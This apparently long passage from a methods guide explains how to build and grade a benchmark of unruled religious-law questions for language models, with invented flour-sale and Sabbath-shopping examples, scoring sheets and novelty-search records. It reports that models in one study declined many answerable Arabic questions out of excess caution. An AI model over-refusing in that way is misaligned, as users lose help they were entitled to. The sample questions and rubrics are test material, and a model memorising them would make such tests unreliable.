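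In an invented example, three rabbis answer 12 pairs of questions. On seven, they agree on the answers and on the fact that decides them, so the builder keeps those pairs unchanged. On three, they differ only because they follow different authorities, so the builder names the authority in the question, as Version A does. On the last two, they don't agree on which fact decides the answers, so the builder drops those pairs, though either version might still work on its own.

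The order matters because a builder who has seen the models' answers could unintentionally choose the feature that makes a favourite model look good or a disappointing one look bad. Asking first also avoids wasting a hundred runs on a Version B that turns out to have no agreed answer.

### Choosing between the two methods

| | Invented technology | New combination |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Slow drafting for each question, perhaps with an engineer's help | One table gives many questions, but each factor needs its own search |
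| Realism | Jurists may dispute the facts or decline to answer | The facts are ordinary and easy to check |
| Likely time before a ruling | Often years, unless the product is nearly ready | Possibly months, once people face the problem |

New combinations usually take less work per question, because the rulings found for one factor help with every case in the table. But existing rulings are hard to search for, since one that covers Rivka's lamp might appear under vending machines, share trading, auctions or time zones. The more familiar the facts are, the more near precedents may also be in a model's training data. An invented implant has fewer precedents, but the writer has to specify everything about it.

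Declining to answer is also harder to justify when a case is realistic, like Rivka's, than when it involves a device that doesn't exist. The jurists who review the questions are likely to find ordinary cases easier too, since they answer similar ones for their own communities.

A major weakness of realistic questions is that real people ask them too, and authorities may then rule on them. Nevins (2019) wrote that halakhic authorities had so far dealt little with the ethics of autonomous machines. An observant user of an AI agent later complained in J. Weekly that there was "almost nowhere to turn" for answers. By March 2026, a post asking whether an agent may run during the Sabbath had gone viral, and rabbis were answering it in the press. ChabadInfo's *May I Have An AI Agent Or Robot Perform Work For Me* reports that Rabbi Yosef Braun has also discussed coding agents on his podcast. A single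 ruling can settle several questions. If an authority on the builder's list decided that software may buy on the Sabbath whenever the user names no day, eight of the 12 open cases would be settled.

Questions about imagined technology tend to stay usable longer than new combinations of familiar facts, but not indefinitely. In 1961, while writing about answering machines, Rabbi Yaakov Breisch imagined a store that would open and sell by itself, and he objected to letting it trade on the Sabbath. Rabbis later drew on his remarks when business websites raised the same problem. A builder can reasonably rely on new combinations for a test needed next month, but it would be sensible to include some invented devices as well if the test has to stay usable for several years.

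## Deciding what a good answer is before anyone has ruled

Without an answer key, the test builder has to decide what earns marks. The builder should write the marking guide along with the question and fix it before any model answers, so that the answers don't influence it. For example, if the guide for the flour question requires a comparison with the sale of one of two garments, and no model makes that comparison, the builder may start to think it was never important.

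*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes "criteria drift", in which people grading language model outputs added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answer and reinterpreted old criteria to fit what the models did. Two of them had wanted every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing the responses they were willing to accept lists where most items were.

The same study found that people had to grade some answers before they could say what they were looking for. Experts in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also changed their criteria after seeing outputs, and it was unclear whether they were improving the criteria or just reacting to those particular outputs.

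A trial run solves most of this problem. The builder collects answers from a few jurists and from models that won't be tested later, marks them with a draft guide, corrects the guide and then freezes it. *RubricCraft* (2026) similarly tests marking criteria against attempted answers. Faults may still turn up after the freeze. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade open-ended legal answers, recommends correcting them in a new version of the guide, recording the change and regrading every affected answer.

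### Four ways to score

| Method | What it measures | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist of sources and distinctions | Whether the answer covers what a competent jurist would cover | An answer can tick every box and still contain a disqualifying error |
| Panel of jurists who answer independently | Which conclusions people trained in the school reach, and why | Few jurists are available, and a majority is not a ruling |
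| Blind comparison of human and model answers | Which answer experts prefer | Experts may prefer longer answers, or ones they already agree with |
| Several accepted conclusions, with marks only for reasoning | Whether the argument is sound | A model may argue equally well for either side |

Checklists make graders more consistent. In a German mock exam that Nagl cites, marks differed by 5.25 points on an 18-point scale among graders without a marking scheme, and by 2.94 points among those with one. But a grader with a checklist can still miss the most important error. In a Polish study, a model graded three model-written judgments for an official exam, using the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, but the committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors.

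Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested checklists against blind comparison in *JudgmentBench*. They had one model write excellent, good and intermediate answers to 30 legal tasks, and 51 practising lawyers assessed them. The ranking from the lawyers' pooled choices between pairs of answers closely matched the intended order, with an average correlation of 0.908, where 1 is a perfect match. The checklist scores barely matched it (0.150), and scoring took more than twice as long. The gap was smaller for single judgments. Lawyers put the better answer first 66.9% of the time in direct comparisons and 54.2% with a checklist.

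The better answers were usually longer, and Yang and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for them, beyond chance, is associated with length. If lawyers only choose between two answers, without giving reasons, their choices also can't show which part of a legal argument failed.

All of these methods need more than one grader. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a guide. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of one professor's marks was 0.58, and averaging the marks of all 17 raised it to 0.96. Few test builders will find 17 Hanafi jurists, but the standard formula for averaging graders gives a reliability of about 0.81 with three graders.

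German examination law has a useful rule for accepting several conclusions. An examiner may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently with weighty reasons, although a weakly argued solution may earn fewer points. Elmahjub and colleagues scored only the final answers in *IslamicLegalBench* because they had no reference reasoning for comparison. A test of unruled questions has to score mainly the reasoning. It should also ask the model each question several times. If the model finds the flour sale valid in five runs and invalid in five, with excellent reasons each time, those reasons probably didn't determine its conclusion.

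These methods work best together. The builder can use the jurists' independent answers to decide what to put on the checklist and which conclusions to accept, then use blind comparison to check whether experts prefer the answers that score higher.

### The law professors' study

Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, used blind comparison on short answers about contract law. Sixteen professors who teach from the same casebook at 14 US law schools took part. They submitted questions that students might ask after class, and the researchers chose 40, with ten each on cases and statutes, doctrine, hypothetical facts, and policy.

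Each professor answered ten of their colleagues' questions, taking about three minutes over each and normally looking nothing up. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 at a similar length, and NotebookLM could consult the casebook. The professors then compared 2,918 pairs of anonymous answers, choosing from each pair the answer they would rather give a student. They could not declare a tie, but they could flag any answer as harmful to learning.

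Gemini won 75.92% of its comparisons with professors, and NotebookLM won 74.75%. The average rate of harmful flags was 3.53% for the models and 12.06% for the professors, although individual professors' rates ranged from 1% to almost 40%. The judging took place in August 2025, so both models are now old.

The design suits fields without one right answer, but the professors labelled 24 of the 40 questions as having a clear answer and only three as lacking a clear rule or precedent. None of those three was a hypothetical, the type most like a question no authority has ruled on. The win rates are therefore weak evidence of how models perform when existing law doesn't settle a case.

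Salinas and colleagues also argue that the judges shared a professional standard, because they agreed more often than their common preference for the models would explain. The judges agreed about 65% of the time on hypotheticals, but two judges who each chose Gemini's answer 74% of the time, and otherwise decided independently, would agree about 62% of the time. The 77% agreement on policy questions is better evidence, because the judges preferred the models about as strongly there.

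The human answers also set a fairly low bar, because the professors wrote them quickly and without research. A religious-law version should give jurists as long as they would spend on a real question.

### What carries over to religious law

Much of this design would work for religious law. Choosing professors who share a casebook is a little like choosing jurists from one school. The harm flag is also useful if the builder defines harm, for example as advice that leads someone to break the law or give up something it permits.

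However, jurists may vote for the answer that shares their own conclusion. A mufti who thinks the flour sale is invalid could prefer any answer that forbids it, even if the argument is poor. The builder can prevent this by pairing only answers that reach the same conclusion.

The standing of the person answering is a harder problem. A student can use a good explanation of contract law whoever wrote it, but people follow a fatwa because they trust the scholar. A blind comparison hides the scholar's identity. Elmahjub and colleagues note that the medieval jurist Ibn Abd al-Barr required a mufti to have moral integrity. They also report that Indonesia's Nahdatul Ulama prohibits chatbots from issuing fatwas, and that the International Islamic Fiqh Academy wants qualified scholars to check AI output on religious matters.

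Even if a model won every comparison, these authorities would not consider its answers valid fatwas. The judges therefore need a narrower question, such as which text they would rather receive as a draft from an assistant.

### When "ask a qualified authority" is a good answer

If only some people are allowed to rule, a model may be right to decline. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) introduced FiqhQA, the encyclopedia-based test that provides the main evidence on how models decline. It has 120 questions in Arabic and English, each with a separate answer for each of the four Sunni schools. GPT-4o scored the models' answers against the published ones, giving 3 for fully correct, 2 for partly correct and 1 for wrong.

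GPT-4o, which graded the answers, was also one of the six models tested, all now out of date. It did best in English, getting 46% of the answers fully right (56% for the Hanafi school and 37% for the Maliki), and got 28% in Arabic. It may have favoured its own answers, although its grades agreed reasonably well with those of human checkers.

The researchers then took a tenth of the questions and told the models to say "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt, or they would go to jail. In Arabic, Gemini 2.0 Flash declined 90% of the time and gave about 1% wrong answers. In English, it declined only 20% of the time and got about 40% wrong. On the full test, without the warning, 77% of its Arabic answers were at least partly correct, against 85% in English. That difference is too small to explain the gap under the warning, so the model probably declined many Arabic questions it could have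 answered.

Every FiqhQA question has a published answer, so a model that answers "I don't know" either lacks that answer or has low confidence in it. On an unruled question, a model may have learned all the relevant law and still be correct to answer that the matter needs a qualified authority. Atif and colleagues quote a jurists' proverb that whoever says "I don't know" has gathered half of knowledge. They also argue that in complex areas such as finance, a competent system should go beyond declining by identifying what the question leaves out and asking for it.

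Some developers want their models to leave rulings to others. Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, describes in *Getting Evals Right for a Jewish AI Chatbot* how it tests the chatbot it launched in March 2026. When a user asks for a rabbinic ruling, an answer passes if it supplies relevant sources and leaves the decision to the user, and fails if it rules directly. This policy is sensible for a public library, but a chatbot that follows it would do badly on a test that requires a ruling, even if it reasons well. Question writers can avoid this conflict by asking the model to draft an opinion for a mufti or rabbi, who will make the decision.

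Even with that wording, deferring is correct if the answer depends on a fact that only the questioner knows or on a decision that the law reserves for a court. It is evasion if the same sentence would fit any question, as "Consult a mufti" would. "A mufti would have to decide whether the custom of the flour trade can replace naming the variety" is specific to the flour question and deserves marks for identifying the issue.

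The builder can also include some settled questions under the same instructions. A model that defers as often on these as on the unruled ones is probably cautious by habit.

### A scoring sheet for the flour question

The sheet below is an invented example for the sale in which software picks the strain of fungus. Jurists would need to check a real one.

| Requirement | Points |
|---|---|
| States that a salam sale requires the variety to be known | 1 |
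| Asks whether a strain is a "variety" in this sense | 2 |
| Cites the sale of one of two garments and links its invalidity to the dispute it invites | 2 |
| Works out what the buyer and seller could still dispute once the grade is fixed | 2 |
| Responds to the best argument against its own conclusion, such as trade custom or a difference in taste | 2 |
| Reaches a conclusion that follows from its reasons, and names a fact that would change it | 1 |

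The builder fixes these rules at the same time:

- "Valid", "invalid" and "valid on a stated condition" can all earn full marks.
- The same error costs marks only once. An answer that gives the wrong reason for the garment ruling loses two points there, but it can still earn the next two by applying its own reason consistently.
- An answer that cites an invented source, or presents another school's rule as Hanafi, gets no more than 4 points.
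- Advice to consult a mufti neither gains nor loses points.

An answer might also take a route that the sheet doesn't cover, such as treating the order as a manufacturing contract (istisna) instead of salam. If the jurists find this defensible, the answer may not need to meet the first two requirements, which are worth three of the ten points. Keeping those points in the total would penalise the answer, but scaling the remaining seven up to ten would give it full marks for less work. Nagl recommends a separate set of requirements for each alternative route, weighted so that equally good answers earn equal marks. A jurist has to examine any route that nobody foresaw.

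Two invented answers show how the sheet works. The first reads, "The sale is invalid because the variety must be known. Consult a mufti." It gets 1 point. The second answer is that the sale is valid. It meets the first four requirements and adds that the sale would be invalid if the contract didn't specify the grain size, but it doesn't mention that the strains might taste different. It gets 8 points.

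### When the panel disagrees

Graders' disagreement about the marking rules can look like disagreement about the law. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three Thai bar examiners mark the same 15 answers to three questions. The examiners had written the questions and model answers before anyone sat the exam.

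The examiners agreed fairly well on two questions, scoring 0.75 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On the third they scored −0.34, which is worse than chance. The official rules didn't cover answers that reached the correct conclusion but left out the decisive section of the statute. One examiner gave such answers 1 or 2 out of 10, while the others gave them 6 to 8. One more sentence in the rules might have prevented most of the disagreement, though this is only one question with five answers.

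The researchers also had 26 language models mark the answers. On the disputed answers, 22 models gave marks in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the stricter examiner's reading. A builder who leaves the marking to a model could therefore lose a legitimate minority view without noticing.

A panel for unruled questions can work in two rounds. The jurists first answer the question separately, then use the draft sheet to mark each other's answers without names. The second round shows whether they consider a colleague's answer wrong or only disagree with it. Here are invented results for four Hanafi jurists:

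| Question | Conclusions | Marks for colleagues who disagreed | Cause | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the flour sale valid? | 2 yes, 2 no | 7 to 9 | They give custom different weight | Keep, and accept both conclusions |
| Has a blind man with a visual implant seen the new moon? | 3 yes, 1 no | 3 to 8 | One assumed that the implant sometimes shows false images | Rewrite, stating how reliable it is |
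| Can a software copy of a dead man revoke his will? | 2 yes, 2 no | 0 to 3 | Each starts from a different area of law | Drop |

The jurists' even split on the flour sale does no harm, because each accepts the opposite answer as good Hanafi reasoning. Unanimity can be a worse sign, because it may mean the question was already settled.

After rewriting the question, the builder should ask at least one new jurist, since the others may defend their earlier answers. All the jurists should agree to keep their answers private, because a published answer could become a ruling.

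### Graders who may be making the law

Jurists of a school can judge whether an answer reports the school's texts accurately and argues in ways the school accepts. If no Hanafi authority has ruled on the flour sale, they are less able to judge whether it is valid. When four jurists agree that a conclusion is wrong, they may be applying Hanafi law or adding to it, and the test's builder often can't tell which.

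Accepting several conclusions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the marks for reasoning also depend on legal opinions. On the flour sheet, trade custom counts as an argument worth answering, but a strict Hanafi might say custom is irrelevant to whether the variety is known. A jurist who rejects the istisna route has likewise decided how far the school's law on manufacturing contracts extends.

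Agreement among the graders also means less if they all trained at the same seminary, since they may only be repeating what it teaches. The builder should recruit from several institutions and publish the graders' training backgrounds, the sheet, and the marks for each requirement, including any dissenter's. A reader who rejects the panel's view of custom can then leave out those two points and recalculate the scores.

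## Checking that no authority has already ruled

Jurists' time is probably the most expensive part of a test like this, and it is wasted if four Hanafis spend a week on the flour question and somebody then finds that Turkey's Diyanet answered it in 2024. The builder therefore searches for existing rulings before convening the panel. The builder fixes the scope, lists the collections to search, searches them in every language in the scope, asks specialists, and then has an AI agent with web access look for anything the people missed. The results go into a novelty record, which is a dated file kept with the question. It lists what people searched, who searched it, and which near precedents they found.

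### Fixing the scope

The flour question already has four authorities, four languages and a closing date of 1 October 2026. The builder still has to decide whether the closing date applies to when a ruling is issued or when it is published, because months may pass between the two.

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, adopted a resolution on artificial intelligence at a meeting in Doha in May 2025. Its *Academy News* (2025) carried the session's resolutions in August, and the web page for *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is dated 20 November. A builder who checked the website in June might have found no text and recorded a question as open a month after the Academy had settled it. The record should therefore give both the adoption date, which shows whether the question was still open, and the publication date,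 which affects what a model could have learned.

The list of authorities also has to be short enough to search properly. Dar al-Ifta, Egypt's fatwa office, runs a secretariat that links fatwa institutions in more than 70 countries. Anyone who lists them all will search most of them badly, so it is better to choose the few that followers of the named school consult.

### Collections of Jewish law

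Four digital collections cover much of the printed literature on halakha. The table draws on Bar-Ilan University's *"Responsa" Project*, the University of Bern's *Bar Ilan Responsa*, Otzar HaHochma, Hebrew College's *Free Library Resources*, and Sefaria's catalogue.

| Collection | What it holds | Form of the text | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-Ilan Responsa Project | 100,000 rulings from about 1,000 years, in over 400 volumes of responsa, plus codes and commentaries | Typed and proofread | Full access by subscription |
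| Otzar HaHochma | Over 156,000 books of all kinds, with about 5,000 more planned each year | Scans with machine-read text | Purchase or library licence |
| HebrewBooks | Over 65,000 out-of-print books and journals, strongest on North American rabbis | Scans, many with machine-read text | Free |
| Sefaria | Responsa from the sixth century onwards, but only ten works on its "Modern" responsa shelf | Digital text | Free |

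How far a searcher can trust an empty result depends on how the text was entered. Bar-Ilan's staff typed and proofread their texts, so a search for an exact phrase should find it. Otzar uses optical character recognition, software that reads words from scanned pages. The company claims very high precision, but even a low error rate affects phrase searches. If the software misread 3% of words (an invented rate), a search for a three-word phrase would miss about 9% of its occurrences. Searching for single words is less likely to miss a passage, but it takes longer because there are more hits to read.

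Searches can also miss rulings because Hebrew writers can include or leave out some vowel letters. Otzar HaHochma has a search option for this. English queries may not help at all. Users could search version 14 of the Bar-Ilan database only in Hebrew when Siegel-Itzkovich reviewed it around 2007 in *Out of Zion comes forth the Torah*.

The free collections are weakest on recent decades, when a ruling on a new product is most likely to have been written. HebrewBooks concentrates on out-of-print books. Sefaria's modern section does not include *Igrot Moshe*, the collected responsa of Moshe Feinstein, but Sefaria files translations of his responsa on critically ill patients in another category. Limiting a search to "Responsa" would miss these translations, so a searcher should search the whole site.

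Rivka's software buys a lamp on the Sabbath when the price falls. A builder who researched this case using only free sites would mostly read rabbis who had never seen a computer, so paid access is worth having, even if only through a library. Otzar's free trial shows only the first 150 pages of each book, so a searcher could not open a ruling on page 300. Otzar also sells smaller editions of its collection, so the record should state which edition the searcher used.

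Many rulings first appear in journals. Broyde published his ruling on the priestly blessing in *Tehumin*, so a search of responsa volumes alone could miss it. The Bar-Ilan database includes 10,000 searchable articles from Torah periodicals, according to the Weizmann Institute. Tel Aviv University's *Jewish Law Databases* lists RAMBI, which indexes articles from thousands of journals and essay collections. Such an index usually shows only that an article exists, so someone still has to obtain and read it. *Guide to Online Resources for Scholarly Jewish Study and Research* (Brand, 2023) lists more tools, including the search site Dicta and the index Halacha Brura.

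According to an opinion piece in J. Weekly, digitised halakhic texts are heavily weighted towards Ashkenazi authors and include far less Sephardic, Mizrahi and women's scholarship. The piece gives no figures, but if the claim is right, finding no ruling in a digital search is weaker evidence that none exists when the question is Sephardic than when it is Ashkenazi. For Sephardic questions, the builder would also have to check printed books and consult specialists.

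Rulings can also be published long after they were written. Sefaria's catalogue includes responsa by Akiva Eiger first printed in 1938, about a century after his death, and thirteenth-century responsa by the Ritva first published in the twentieth century. This is another reason to claim only that no ruling was public by a certain date.

### Collections of Islamic law

Islamic law has no obvious counterpart to the Bar-Ilan database. Dar al-Ifta's *Egypt's Grand Mufti unveils outcomes of the second international symposium* describes a "Global Developmental Fatwa Bank" that gathers fatwas from several institutions. The bank covers only developmental and humanitarian issues, so it probably contains nothing on the flour sale. The searcher has to check each authority separately.

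The International Islamic Fiqh Academy is the easiest authority to check. Its resolution on AI was only number 258, so a person can read every title in an afternoon. But some titles don't state their subject. The Academy lists a 1986 decision called "Answering the Questions of the International Institute of Islamic Thought", and later ones that answer questions from a standards institute. A ruling on a new food or contract could easily be inside one of these, so the searcher has to open them.

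Some fatwa sites are too big to browse. An archived copy of IslamQA's Arabic section from November 2009 already held 15,862 fatwas. The searcher has to rely on the site's search box, and should first test it on a ruling known to be there. If a search for "salam" doesn't return the site's own page on salam contracts, an empty result for the flour question is only weak evidence that the site has no ruling on it.

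National offices answer far more questions than anyone can search. According to Dar al-Ifta's *A Year in Review*, the head of Egypt's office put its total for 2022 at 1.5 million fatwas, which is about 4,100 a day.

Published fatwas on yoga are scattered. *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning* (Jan, 2026) collected 14 from institutions and scholars in places as far apart as Zambia, Pakistan and Singapore. Two came from YouTube videos, the Indonesian council's came from a PDF in Indonesian, and Malaysia's national ruling came from a Malay page on the website of one state's mufti. Somebody who read only English web pages would miss the original sources of these four, although news reports might lead to some of them.

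### Searching for the reason as well as the device

Searching for the product's name is quick and finds recent rulings, but it misses every ruling from before the product existed and any newer one that uses another name for it. The searcher also needs terms for the feature that a ruling would depend on.

Some nineteenth-century rabbis wrote about devices that people set before the Sabbath and leave to run, though none wrote about shopping agents. According to Sefaria, the Polish collection *Shoel uMeshiv* was among the first to discuss Sabbath timers. A search for Rivka's question should cover timers, as well as the vending machines and opened water channels that rabbis already use as comparisons. Searching for legal terms often works even better. J. Weekly reports that an AI system relied on grama (indirect action) and davar she'eino mitkaven (an unintended result) when asked whether a person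 may walk past motion-sensor lights on the Sabbath. A search for those terms will find relevant rulings about lamps, doors and animals that don't mention sensors.

For the flour question, a searcher might start with the terms below, which a native speaker trained in Hanafi law should check and extend.

| What to search for | Arabic | Turkish | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product | brutin fitri | mikoprotein | fungus protein |
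| The contract | salam, salaf | selem | bai salam |
| The condition | naw' (variety) | nevi, çeşit | qism |
| The operative feature | jahala (uncertainty) with niza' (dispute) | bilinmezlik with niza | jahalat with niza |

The search in the product row will probably return pages on whether fungus protein is lawful to eat. The search in the last row is more likely to find something relevant, such as a ruling on selling wheat or cotton when the seller may choose the variety.

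The searcher then tries to find more precedents by reading the works that each near precedent cites and looking for later works that cite it. The Bar-Ilan database makes this easier because its texts link to one another. The searcher can stop when new hits keep citing rulings already on the list.

### Asking specialists and an AI agent

A specialist may know of a ruling that no database contains. Broyde learned from another scholar about Rabbi Harel's responsum on the priestly blessing. The builder should ask at least one person who knows each listed authority's work and one who writes about the subject, such as Islamic sales law.

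"Has anyone ruled on this?" is a poor question, because a busy scholar can answer "not that I know of" without thinking about it. Asking for the three nearest rulings forces the specialist to search memory and shelves. The reply should also state what the specialist checked. In an invented example:

> I have read the flour question. I know of no published ruling on it by the four listed authorities. The closest I know are the sale of one of two garments and a fatwa on cotton of mixed varieties, which I attach. On 5 October 2026 I checked the Urdu collections in my own library. I did not check any Turkish sources. I once heard a mufti who is not on your list answer a similar question in a lesson, and he allowed the sale.

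The last sentence makes writing to him worthwhile, because the builder would not otherwise know that an answer is in circulation and might soon appear in print.

Asking an authority whether it has ruled on a question can also prompt it to rule. Fatwa offices answer questions from the public, and Dar al-Ifta's *FatwaPro* reports that the office's app answered 2,475 of them in English and French in 2025. A builder who submits the flour question there may receive a fatwa on it. It is safer to write to a librarian or researcher at the office, describe the legal issue in general terms, and ask only what the office has already published.

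The builder uses the AI agent last because doing so may expose the question. The agent should run under an agreement that the provider won't train on the conversation, and preferably come from a different developer than the models under test. The builder asks it for a link to any ruling it finds and the ruling's exact words, and a person opens every link.

In *AI for Halacha*, Mann, who answers questions for the Eretz Hemdah institute in Jerusalem, explains why a person has to do this check. He thinks AI can help a scholar who checks everything reach relevant opinions faster. But he calls it "totally unreliable", because it can cite sources that don't exist, or overlook part of a question and return the answer to a similar case. In a novelty search, the second mistake would make a near precedent look like a direct ruling, and the builder would discard a good question.

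Jan's study shows that a chatbot can also miss rulings that exist. In June 2025 he asked ChatGPT, running the now outdated GPT-4o, for each of the 14 rulings on yoga. In three cases it wrongly reported that the scholar or institution had not ruled, or had not addressed yoga by name. In a fourth, it cited a fatwa about fire cupping, a treatment with heated cups, instead of the institution's ruling on yoga. In all four cases it guessed that yoga was allowed, although the authorities forbid it. It also linked to the video in which the preacher Assim al-Hakeem forbids yoga, but wrote that he permits it.

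Current agents are probably much better at this. But Jan's questions were easier than a novelty search, since each named the authority whose ruling the model had to find.

### Rulings that a search can't reach

Most answers never become public. Al Sadafy's *58,276 fatwas issued last year* reports that Dubai's religious affairs department issued only about 5,046 of its fatwas online in about 2010, or 9%, and gave several thousand by telephone. Al-Azhar's fatwa corner at the Cairo book fair handled more than 2,000 fatwas a day in January 2026, according to Dialogue Across Borders. Rabbis likewise answer many questions in conversation, as Mordechai Willig did when Broyde asked him about the blessing.

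A question still counts as not ruled on if an authority has only answered it privately. But if a fatwa office confirms that it has privately answered the exact question several times, the builder should probably drop the question, because the office has a settled view and may publish it at any time.

A ruling given in a recorded lesson may be on YouTube, where text searches won't find it unless somebody has transcribed it. A model may still have been trained on a transcript of it. If the list of authorities includes people who teach by video, the searcher should look through their channels and use automatic transcripts where they exist.

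Paywalls make rulings harder to find, but a ruling in a subscription database still counts as public when the builder claims that no authority has ruled. It may also be in a model's training data. If nobody on the team can open a relevant book, the team records its title under material not covered.

### Sorting what the search finds

A search can return a direct ruling, a ruling that settles the case by implication, a near precedent, or something irrelevant. The rulings below are invented, except the one about the garment sale.

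| Class | Hit for the flour question | What the builder does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ruling | Diyanet answers a company that sells fungus flour and lets software choose the strain | Drops the question |
| Settles it by implication | Deoband rules that a salam sale of any crop is invalid if the seller may choose the variety, even at a fixed grade | Drops the question or changes the facts |
| Near precedent | The sale of one of two garments is invalid because it invites dispute | Keeps the question and records the ruling |
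| Irrelevant | Dar al-Ifta rules that fungus protein is lawful to eat | Notes it and moves on |

Reviewers usually find it hardest to tell a ruling that settles the case from a near precedent. They can ask whether a jurist who accepted the old ruling could still give either answer to the new question without contradicting himself. A jurist who accepted the garment ruling could, so that ruling is only a near precedent. The invented Deoband ruling settles the case unless he denies that fungus counts as a crop, and then the question would be about whether it does.

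Two people should sort the hits separately and send any disagreement to a specialist. They might well disagree about whether the Yeshiva.co answer that forbids automatic Sabbath sales applies to Rivka's lamp. If it covers a Jewish buyer as well as a Jewish seller, it settles her case for anyone who follows it, and the builder would have to name a different authority in the question, such as the Maharshag.

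Sometimes an authority indicates that a question is open. In Resolution 258, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy ruled that developing and using AI is permissible in principle, subject to conditions, and recommended a study of whether the law may grant AI legal personality. The recommendation is good evidence that the Academy had not answered the question of legal personality by May 2025, though other authorities may have. It also means that a ruling may be coming. The resolution refers to earlier ones on smart contracts and on praying behind a radio or television broadcast, which are worth reading as possible near precedents.

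A search on that topic would also find *The Legal Effects and Implications of Granting Legal Personality to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an academic article on Iranian and European law. It counts as irrelevant because it is not a ruling by an authority on the list, but its notes might cite such a ruling. Blog posts and forum threads, like the pages Broyde's reviewer found, don't count as rulings either. The builder should still record them, because a model may have learned the argument from them.

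### Measuring the search

A search that finds no ruling is stronger evidence that none exists when the searchers are good at finding rulings that do exist. Search recall is the share of existing rulings that a search procedure finds, and a test builder can measure it by testing the procedure on known rulings.

Someone who won't take part in the search chooses, say, 60 published rulings within the scope and rewrites each as a test question, leaving out the authority's name and the ruling's own legal terms. That person then mixes the 60 questions with the real candidates, so that the searchers don't know which ones came from rulings and don't look harder for those. The rulings should come from printed books, journal footnotes or specialists. If they came from a keyword search of the Bar-Ilan database, another keyword search there would find nearly all of them and prove very little.

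Suppose the team finds 57 of the 60, for an estimated recall of 95%. With so few rulings, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 86% to 99%. The three misses are worth examining closely, because if all three were in Turkish, the team needs a better Turkish searcher.

To estimate the chance that a ruling exists when a search finds none, the builder needs the search's recall and a guess at what share of candidates have a ruling. Suppose that share is 30%. Out of 1,000 candidates, 300 have a ruling, and a search with 95% recall finds 285 of them and misses 15. It also finds nothing for the 700 candidates without a ruling. That makes 715 candidates with no ruling found, of which 15, or about 2%, have one. With 70% recall, the search misses 90 rulings and finds nothing for 790 candidates, so the chance rises to about 11%.

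If *b* is the share of candidate questions with a ruling and *r* is the search's recall, the chance that a ruling exists despite an empty search is *b*(1 − *r*) / [*b*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *b*)]. This assumes that the searchers never mistake another page for a ruling.

| Recall | If 30% of candidates have a ruling | If 60% have one |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 2% | 7% |
| 86% | 6% | 17% |
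| 70% | 11% | 31% |

If the search had 70% recall, a test of 100 questions that passed it would include about 11 (first column) or 31 (second column) that already have a published answer. Recall of 70% is realistic for a careless search. GPT-4o found a ruling by the right authority for 10 of Jan's 14 questions, or 71%, although 14 is too few for a firm estimate.

The builder can check the 30% guess against the search results. If the team finds rulings on 57 of 200 candidates and its recall is 95%, the true number is about 57 / 0.95 = 60, or 30%. Rulings will probably be more common for candidates about ordinary facts than for those about imaginary devices, so it makes sense to calculate the rate separately for each group.

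The measured recall is probably somewhat too high, even when the team does everything right, because somebody already knew of each of the 60 test rulings, and a ruling that nobody remembers is harder to find.

### What two searchers can add

If two people search the same candidates independently, the overlap between their results gives a rough estimate of how much both have missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch are marked.

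In an invented example with 200 candidates, Aisha finds rulings on 40, Selim finds rulings on 36, and 30 candidates are on both lists. Aisha found 30 of Selim's 36, or 83%. If she also found 83% of all the candidates that have rulings, there are 40 / 0.83, or about 48, of them. Together, Aisha and Selim found 40 + 36 − 30 = 46, so they missed about two. The other 154 candidates are kept, and only about 1% of them should have a ruling. Because of chance, the number missed could be anywhere from none to about five.

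This estimate is too optimistic if both searchers use the same databases. Suppose another 20 candidates have rulings only in printed books that nobody has digitised. Neither searcher can find these, so their lists don't change and the estimate is still 48. The true total is 68, so they have missed 22, and 14% of the 154 surviving candidates have a ruling.

The problem also occurs within a single database. Both searchers will find a ruling that uses the obvious words, but both may miss one that discusses the same issue under the laws of inheritance. The overlap then consists mostly of rulings that are easy to find, which makes both searchers look more thorough than they are.

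The remedy is to give them different methods. Aisha might search the databases, while Selim goes through printed indexes and journals and writes to specialists. Both still have to cover the whole scope. If Aisha searched only in Arabic and Selim only in Urdu, their lists would hardly overlap, and the estimate would be far too high. An overlap of 10 instead of 30, for example, would raise it to 144 rulings.

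Two people who work on the same tradition usually know the same famous books, so their searches will still not be fully independent, and the estimate of what they missed is best read as a minimum. The test with 60 known rulings is a useful check on that estimate because those rulings come from outside both searches.

### A filled-in novelty record

The record below is for the flour question and uses the scope given earlier. The garment ruling and al-Quduri's conditions are real. The people, dates, counts and other results are invented.

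| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Question | Flour sale, version 3; full text attached |
| School | Hanafi |
| Authorities | International Islamic Fiqh Academy; Dar al-Ifta, Egypt; Diyanet, Turkey; Deoband fatwa office, India |
| Languages | Arabic, English, Turkish, Urdu |
| Closing date | Published by 1 October 2026; resolutions adopted by then also count if the authority confirms them |
| Searchers | Aisha K., websites and databases, 2–4 October; Selim Y., printed collections and journals, 2–5 October; neither saw the other's results |
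| Search terms | 46 queries on the product, the contract, the variety condition and uncertainty that leads to dispute; list attached |
| Check on the search tools | Each site's search returned a salam ruling already known to be there |
| Direct rulings | None |
| Rulings that settle the case | None |
| Near precedents | Sale of one of two garments; al-Quduri's condition that the variety be known; a Deoband fatwa on cotton of mixed varieties |
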